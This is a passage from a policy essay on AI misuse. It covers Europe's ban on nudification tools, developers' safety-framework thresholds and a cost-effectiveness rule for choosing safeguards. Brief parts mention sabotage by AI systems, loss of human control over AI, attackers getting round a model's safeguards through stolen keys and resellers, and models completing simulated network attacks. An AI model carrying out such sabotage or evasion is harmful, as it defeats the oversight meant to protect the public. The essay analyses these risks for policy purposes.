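Shultz and colleagues argue that European rules apply only after the harm has occurred, depend on victims to find and report the images, and place the strictest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the images are on small sites. They want search engines to drop every page of a site once the authorities have seized it. They also want duties for the app stores, payment companies and hosts that the trade depends on.

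Removal duties can also lead platforms to delete lawful material. Critics of the American law say it seriously risks discouraging lawful speech, 404 Media reports. A platform that has two days to decide, and faces a penalty only for leaving an image up, has a reason to delete the image before checking whether the law requires it.

### The European ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), also covers video and audio. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is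 higher.

Under the deal lawmakers reached in May, the ban also covers companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A company can therefore break the law with a general-purpose image editor that it never intended for undressing people.

On the first day of the EU ban, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is only one case, but it is consistent with the law reaching businesses inside the union first. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the unenforced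 ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

An audit on the first day can show only whether sites complied in advance. Regulators have barely started, and the European Commission is taking comments on its guidelines until 8 January 2027. But even if enforcement led every site to block European visitors, five visits in six would continue, because only about 6.3 million of the sites' 38 million visits in October came from the EU. European users could also try to get around a block by disguising their location.

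Earlier action against a single site seems to have done little to reduce its total traffic. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority barred one prominent service from processing Italian users' data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025). That month the service's main address received 1.98 million visits worldwide, more than twice its average earlier in the year. The figure doesn't show how many Italians stopped using the service.

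Investigators also need a way to prove that a site breaks the law. If a site undresses an invented woman in a test, its operator could claim that it would have refused to undress a real one, but uploading a real woman's photograph without her consent would repeat the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either see how the sites process images or allow tests with photographs donated for the purpose.

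The Commission is also using a different law, the Digital Services Act, to put pressure on distributors. It has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop the spread of nudification tools, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. But pressure on the stores won't affect the websites' regular visitors, most of whom go there directly. The ban also doesn't clearly cover the open-weight models these tools are built on, although Shultz and colleagues had asked for it to cover misuse of those models. Banning one website leaves the model available to whoever builds the next.

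### What victims can do

Scammers need their victim to reply, trust them and pay, and the victim has a chance to stop the fraud at each step. The Arup employee could have ended the video call and rung the finance chief on a known number, and a company can require a second person to approve large payments. These safeguards work whether or not the voice is artificial.

A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her has no such step to refuse. She can keep her photographs offline, which would limit her social life considerably, but other people may still post them. She can report the image once she knows about it, but others may have seen it by then. Protection against fake sexual images therefore depends more on safeguards that other people operate than protection against fraud does.

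Potential hacking victims can do a great deal to protect themselves, since the attackers in Anthropic's cases got in through familiar weaknesses. Voters can be sceptical of what they see, though scepticism also helps politicians dismiss genuine recordings. Individuals cannot protect themselves against an epidemic before it starts, so preventing one depends more on controls over advice and materials.

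### Harms with formal thresholds

The largest developers treat some harms much more formally than others. Each has published a framework with capability thresholds at which it promises stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, won't release a model that reaches "High" capability in biology without safeguards it judges sufficient. Ordinary usage policies, by contrast, forbid certain uses, and companies enforce them mostly after release.

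Anthropic's July 2026 policy has thresholds in four areas: making known chemical or biological weapons, making new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automating research. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation.

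| Harm or ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Speeding up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | Threshold removed | Threshold added |
| Fraud and sexual images | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |

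Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, even though much of the misuse the company reports is hacking. The company says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns. Even without a threshold, it restricts hacking on its strongest models.

OpenAI explains its choices with five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to repair.

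Fake nudes might pass the test of newness, because cost and scale count, but they fail on severity because OpenAI's definition includes neither humiliation nor fear. Fraud fails because its losses are spread across many small crimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in 2026 to meet its legal duties, includes among its severe harms more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 came from 22,364 separate complaints, which that measure would not add together.

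### Persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI included persuasion in its original 2023 framework but removed it in April 2025. The company said the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to forbid political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations. Evidence from elections gives the decision some support, because covert operations found few readers and campaign messages hardly moved voters. Testing a model's persuasiveness before release would also do little to predict whether people will pay attention to its messages.

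Critics thought OpenAI was lowering its standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks, though he acknowledged that other laboratories did some of the same things. Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were split, with some praising the clearer categories. It also noted a change to OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk.

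A few months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was asking whether persuasion had become a catastrophe of the kind it defines, while Google DeepMind was preparing for a model powerful enough to cause severe harm that way. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters make such preparation reasonable, although a persuasive model still has to get people to listen.

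OpenAI has since returned to the subject because European rules for the most capable models cover harmful manipulation. Its governance framework now includes the topic but sets no risk levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. That is probably right for influence operations, which need time and many messages and so leave evidence for investigators to find.

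### What rivals do

The companies' frameworks also deal with displacement. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic once promised to keep its own models' risk acceptably low whatever others did. In February 2026 it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace.

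In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. It added that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The obvious danger is that each company treats the others' weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

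For sexual images, substitutes already exist. No company's threshold would delay the release of an image editor that undresses people. Europe's new ban could delay it, because a company that releases such an editor without reasonable protections breaks the law, whatever its framework covers.

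## How to divide effort between common and catastrophic misuse

In their frameworks, frontier developers rank harms mainly by how bad a single event could be, while incident records show how often people report each harm. A developer deciding where to put its next ten engineers needs to know both, as well as how much harm those engineers could prevent. Fake nudes are very common, but ten more engineers can do little about them at a company whose models already refuse to make them.

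### A rule for comparing safeguards

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood times impact and then spend effort in proportion to expected harm, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Spending in proportion to harm wastes money when a risk is large but the organisation can hardly affect it. It makes more sense to compare safeguards like this:

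value for money = expected harm × share of it the safeguard would prevent ÷ cost

Expected harm is the number of acts times their average severity. For events so rare that most years have none, it is the yearly chance times the severity. A company should weigh the harm a safeguard prevents against the spending on salaries and computing and the trouble to ordinary users whom it wrongly blocks. It should also compare how much harm additional spending would prevent, because its first filter for virus instructions may prevent a great deal of harm and its tenth almost none.

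The hypothetical tool drew in 950,000 extra minor offenders and five extra experts. If each person commits one act, the two groups do equal harm when an expert's act is 190,000 times as bad as a minor offender's (950,000 ÷ 5).

Suppose a frontier developer can spend the same amount on either of two filters. One stops only 5% of minor offenders, because most use other companies' tools. The other stops 60% of experts, because they need the best models. The first filter prevents 47,500 minor acts and the second prevents three expert ones, so they are equally valuable if an expert act is about 15,800 times as bad as a minor one (47,500 ÷ 3). If it is 100,000 times as bad, minor offenders do more harm in total, but the developer still prevents more harm by working on the experts.

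| Change to the example | Balance point |
|---|---|
| None | 15,800 |
| The minor filter stops 1% instead of 5% | 3,200 |
| The minor filter stops 20% | 63,300 |
| The expert filter stops 30% instead of 60% | 31,700 |
| The expert filter stops everyone | 9,500 |
| There are 50 extra experts instead of five | 1,600 |
| There is one extra expert | 79,200 |
| The expert filter costs ten times as much | 158,300 |

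The inputs multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them moves the balance point tenfold. Some inputs can't be that wrong. For example, the expert filter already stops 60%, so even a perfect one would only lower the balance point to 9,500. But the number of experts could easily be off by a factor of ten, because skilled offenders hide and a better model could add many more of them within a year.

The right priority also depends on who is choosing it. A regulator that can act against nudification sites and payment companies might stop 20% of the minor offenders and 5% of the experts for the same money, which would put its balance point at 760,000. A regulator and a frontier developer could therefore agree on every fact about the harm and rightly choose opposite priorities.

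Severity is the hardest input to estimate, but the balance point gives people a specific comparison to debate. Suppose the minor act is a fake nude and the expert act is a theft of 30 million passenger records. The theft is 15,800 times as bad as the fake if one fake is as bad as about 1,900 leaked records. Some people would consider a fake far worse than that, and by their judgment the filter against fakes is the better use of effort.

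The comparison comes out differently for epidemics. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI coaching would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A filter that prevented 60% of them would save 7,200 lives a year on average. Preventing 47,500 fakes a year would be worth as much only if about seven fakes were as bad as one death. But the 2025 novice trial found little sign of coaching that good. If Righetti's figure were a hundred times too high, about 660 fakes would have to be as bad as one death, and reasonable people could disagree about whether they are.

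### Real inputs for hacking

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried something similar in dollars. They multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success for ten kinds of cyberattack, sorted by the attacker's skill. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then asked how much that would rise if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

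| Attackers | Typical crimes | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two least skilled groups | Phishing, common malware, payment fraud, ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
| Middle group | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $18 billion |
| Two most skilled groups | Attacks on suppliers, infrastructure and whole nations | $0.25 billion |

These results support the argument from mass demand less strongly than they appear to, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves. They call the large share of low-skill crime "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They also assume that a model at this level gives states very little help. If that assumption is wrong, the bottom row could be much larger.

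Their guesses about safeguards are more useful because they show that two safeguards can work best against different groups. They assume that ordinary safety filters leave 60% of the added harm from the least skilled attackers and 45% of that from the most skilled. Limiting access to vetted customers would leave 0.1% and 9%. The second figure is higher because a state can pose as a legitimate business more easily than an amateur can. Vetting would therefore work best against common crime, the reverse of the expert filter in the invented example. But the estimates don't seem to allow for attackers who switch to another company's model, which amateurs can often do.

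Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology and concluded that there was too little evidence for any numerical estimate. The rule is therefore hardest to use where a single event could do the most harm.

### Harms that are already happening

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the scientific evidence published in February, has the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It states that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm" and that advances may bring risks that have not yet materialised, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. That wording is consistent with giving priority to either common or catastrophic misuse. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, and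 it treats both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress before 2030 as possible.

Li and colleagues argue for more attention to what they call existing risks, those already observed causing harm. They consider some work on existential risk essential for long-term planning, but they want to know how often each harm happens and to whom before deciding how to reduce it. They also argue that existing harms "can accumulate over time into more severe harms", such as harms to democracy.

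Li and colleagues' strongest argument is that developers will rarely do this work unless somebody rewards or forces them, because most of the people harmed in the incidents they studied had never used the system involved. That is a good reason for governments to step in. It doesn't favour common harms over catastrophic ones, though, because most victims of an epidemic caused with an AI system's help wouldn't have used the system either.

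People can also measure whether a safeguard against present harms works. Singapore, for example, could compare the number of scam texts before and after it introduced its registry of senders, but nobody can count the epidemics that a filter prevented. If two safeguards look equally good, a company will learn more from the one whose effect it can measure.

Putting existing harms first gives a harm no weight until someone has suffered it. Before 2023, a ranking by observed harm would have put the use of AI to make fake nudes from a single photograph near the bottom. A few years without an AI-assisted epidemic are little evidence of how likely one is, so the same ranking could be just as wrong about biological misuse.

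### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan instead consider where defences work, and argue that "the primary defenses against misuse must be located downstream of models". Their main example is phishing. An attacker collects public information about an employee, asks a model for a persuasive email, and uses the password that the employee gives away. Each request looks innocent, and only the attacker knows that they are part of a phishing attack. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email.

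This is right about fraud and much of hacking. It is less convincing when the request itself reveals the harm, such as a request to undress a woman in a photograph. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a model's refusals can "create friction against casual threat actors", and most of the people the mass-demand argument describes are casual. Users made millions of images when Grok removed a little of that friction.

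They would put defences against bioterrorism at the points where people buy materials and order DNA. They regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about weapons is widely available online. Screening DNA orders protects against everyone, including people who never use AI. But their advice is mainly for governments. A developer can't screen DNA orders, and it still has to decide what its own staff should do. It could accept all of their advice and still build a filter for instructions on making viruses.

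Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the kind of calculation that the rule requires. They argue that "AI risk probabilities lack meaningful epistemic foundations" because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more.

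That objection is fair when someone multiplies two guesses and treats the result as a fact. But a company that puts forty people on biology and four on fraud has already made a judgement about the relative harms, even if it never writes down a number. It can use the balance point without knowing the actual probability of an attack, by working out how likely an attack would have to be to justify its budget and then considering whether that likelihood is believable.

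Their alternative is "no regret" policies, which help whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and money for defenders to use AI. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives such resilience an important role, alongside safeguards whose limits it describes as significant.

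Resilience is hard to fund. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk from AI-assisted hackers, and that limiting access to advanced models might help for a short time.

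### Harms that nobody can undo

People who prioritize preventing catastrophe usually argue that society can't learn from the first disaster if it is enormous. X restricted Grok's image feature after a little over two weeks, which could not undo the harm to the women already pictured but could prevent more such images. Nobody could stop an epidemic that way, so waiting for clear evidence does far more harm.

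The speed of progress adds to the case. Anterola and colleagues report tests of AI systems on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, although it had a smaller computing budget than the later models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed 11. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. A simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one. Still, a company that based its budget for preventing hacking on the 2024 result would have found it badly out of date within two years.

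Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if organisations carried on as usual, and at 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The nine-point drop matters more for setting priorities than the 21%, because it is the part of the risk that the experts think those efforts could remove. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks may show larger drops simply because they have further to fall.

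The experts' definition of "catastrophe" included a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses. If cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would cross that line without any single attack being a disaster. An expert who expected AI to make ordinary fraud and hacking a bit worse could therefore have given a high estimate. The experts gave all 24 risks, including fraud and scams, more than 5% even with the pragmatic efforts. The survey shows that experts are worried, but not that they worry more about rare, sudden events than about common crime.

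Some kinds of catastrophic misuse call for restricting the capabilities that enable them. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) argues for "targeted interventions on certain capabilities", such as controlling who can use some models and what for. Targeted restrictions are easier to defend than restricting everything a powerful model can do, since very few people need detailed help with a dangerous virus.

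A large enough disaster outweighs every other harm at any probability above zero, so the case for putting catastrophe first sets no limit on spending unless we also consider what the money achieves. Even someone who cares only about epidemics should stop adding biology filters once another filter would prevent almost nothing, and spend the money on vaccines or DNA screening instead.

### Time to prepare

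Safeguards on the best models don't protect against other models that copy their abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people would try them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of people's hands indefinitely.

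Her reason is that matching last year's best model gets cheaper each year, even as training the best new one gets more expensive. Something that needs a huge computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years, so a government trying to block a fixed ability, such as help with making smallpox, would have to watch more and more people.

She proposes treating the gap between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build cyberdefence tools, screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. A company can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and researchers can add to it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument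 that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

How much the buffer helps depends on a simple subtraction:

months without protection = months needed to prepare − months of advance warning − length of the buffer

If a defence takes 24 months to build and the buffer lasts six, society goes 18 months without protection. Delaying an open release by three months cuts this to 15 months, while using a forecast to start work a year earlier cuts it to six. Toner thought the buffer was often about two years, but Kapoor and Narayanan now put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months, not years". If they are right, work on such a defence has to begin before the ability exists.

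If-then commitments, in which a company promises stronger safeguards only once a model shows a dangerous ability, are a problem when defenses take a long time to put in place. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), their appeal is that nobody pays for difficult and costly measures on models that don't need them. That works for a filter that a company can switch on in a week, but not for a vaccine factory or for hospitals that need two years to replace old computers.

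Toner admits that her plan could fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together. It could also fail if nobody uses the buffer to prepare. The buffer for fake nudes lasted about five years, until general-purpose image models made them easy to create in 2023, but the American removal law and the European ban on the tools both came later.

### Shared tools and separate specialists

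A virologist can't easily replace someone who investigates scam accounts, and each filter needs its own tests, but much of the underlying work is the same for common and catastrophic misuse. Hackers used stolen access keys, and a reseller's customer got Claude to write a grant application about viruses. A team that finds stolen keys and dishonest resellers makes misuse harder for all of them.

Saeri and colleagues point out that model-level measures, such as protecting weights or classifying outputs, can reduce many risks at once. The cyber risk priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include shared reporting of serious incidents and monitoring of groups of AI agents to detect coordinated misuse. Both would also expose less skilled offenders.

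Monitoring can also correct mistaken fears. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) recommends asking whether a system could be used for some harm, how well it works for that purpose, and whether people really use it that way. In the 1980s, for example, American analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. A company that watches only for misuse by biologists, or only for ordinary fraud, might similarly miss the other threat.

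Shared tools also reduce the risk from misjudging severity. Suppose better account checks cost the same as either filter in the invented example and would stop 3% of minor offenders and 30% of experts. The table shows the harm each safeguard prevents, measured in equivalent minor acts.

| Safeguard | Expert act 1,000 times as bad | 15,800 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor filter | 47,500 | 47,500 | 47,500 |
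| Expert filter | 3,000 | 47,400 | 3,000,000 |
| Account checks | 30,000 | 52,200 | 1,528,500 |

The account checks are the best choice only near the balance point, but they always prevent at least half as much harm as the better filter. A company that picks the wrong filter may prevent almost none. How common tools like the account checks are is an empirical question, and more fraud monitoring will not help a filter detect a dangerous virus.

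### What companies spend

Work on common misuse and work on catastrophic misuse compete only if their combined budget is fixed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from paying customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan is concerned with loss of human control over AI, but the same accounting applies to misuse. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of the spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that customers would lose less service if the computing power came from capability research. A company could therefore expand its fraud team by drawing on capability research instead of its biology team.

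Gan also cites two proposals for how much to spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, though a pledge doesn't show what was actually spent. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The first proposal was about controlling future models and the second covered nearly everything, so neither helps decide how to split money between fraud and biological misuse.

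Anthropic, at least, can afford both a fraud team and a biology team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Computing power is a tighter limit. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Any filter that checks every request uses some of that pool, whatever misuse it looks for. Mowshowitz also thinks that in the filing the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it was writing for investors.

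None of these figures separates spending on sexual images, fraud, hacking and biology. The published frameworks suggest that companies put catastrophic risks first, but they are weak evidence of how companies spend money. A small team of specialists can write a threshold for biological weapons. Reviewing reports of child abuse images and closing scam accounts every day may take far more people, and no framework covers that work. Companies may therefore write mostly about catastrophic risks while spending most of their misuse budget on common harms, or their spending may match their stated priorities. To settle the question, a developer would have to publish its staff numbers and computing costs for each kind of misuse, preferably with an estimate of how many of the people it stopped went elsewhere.
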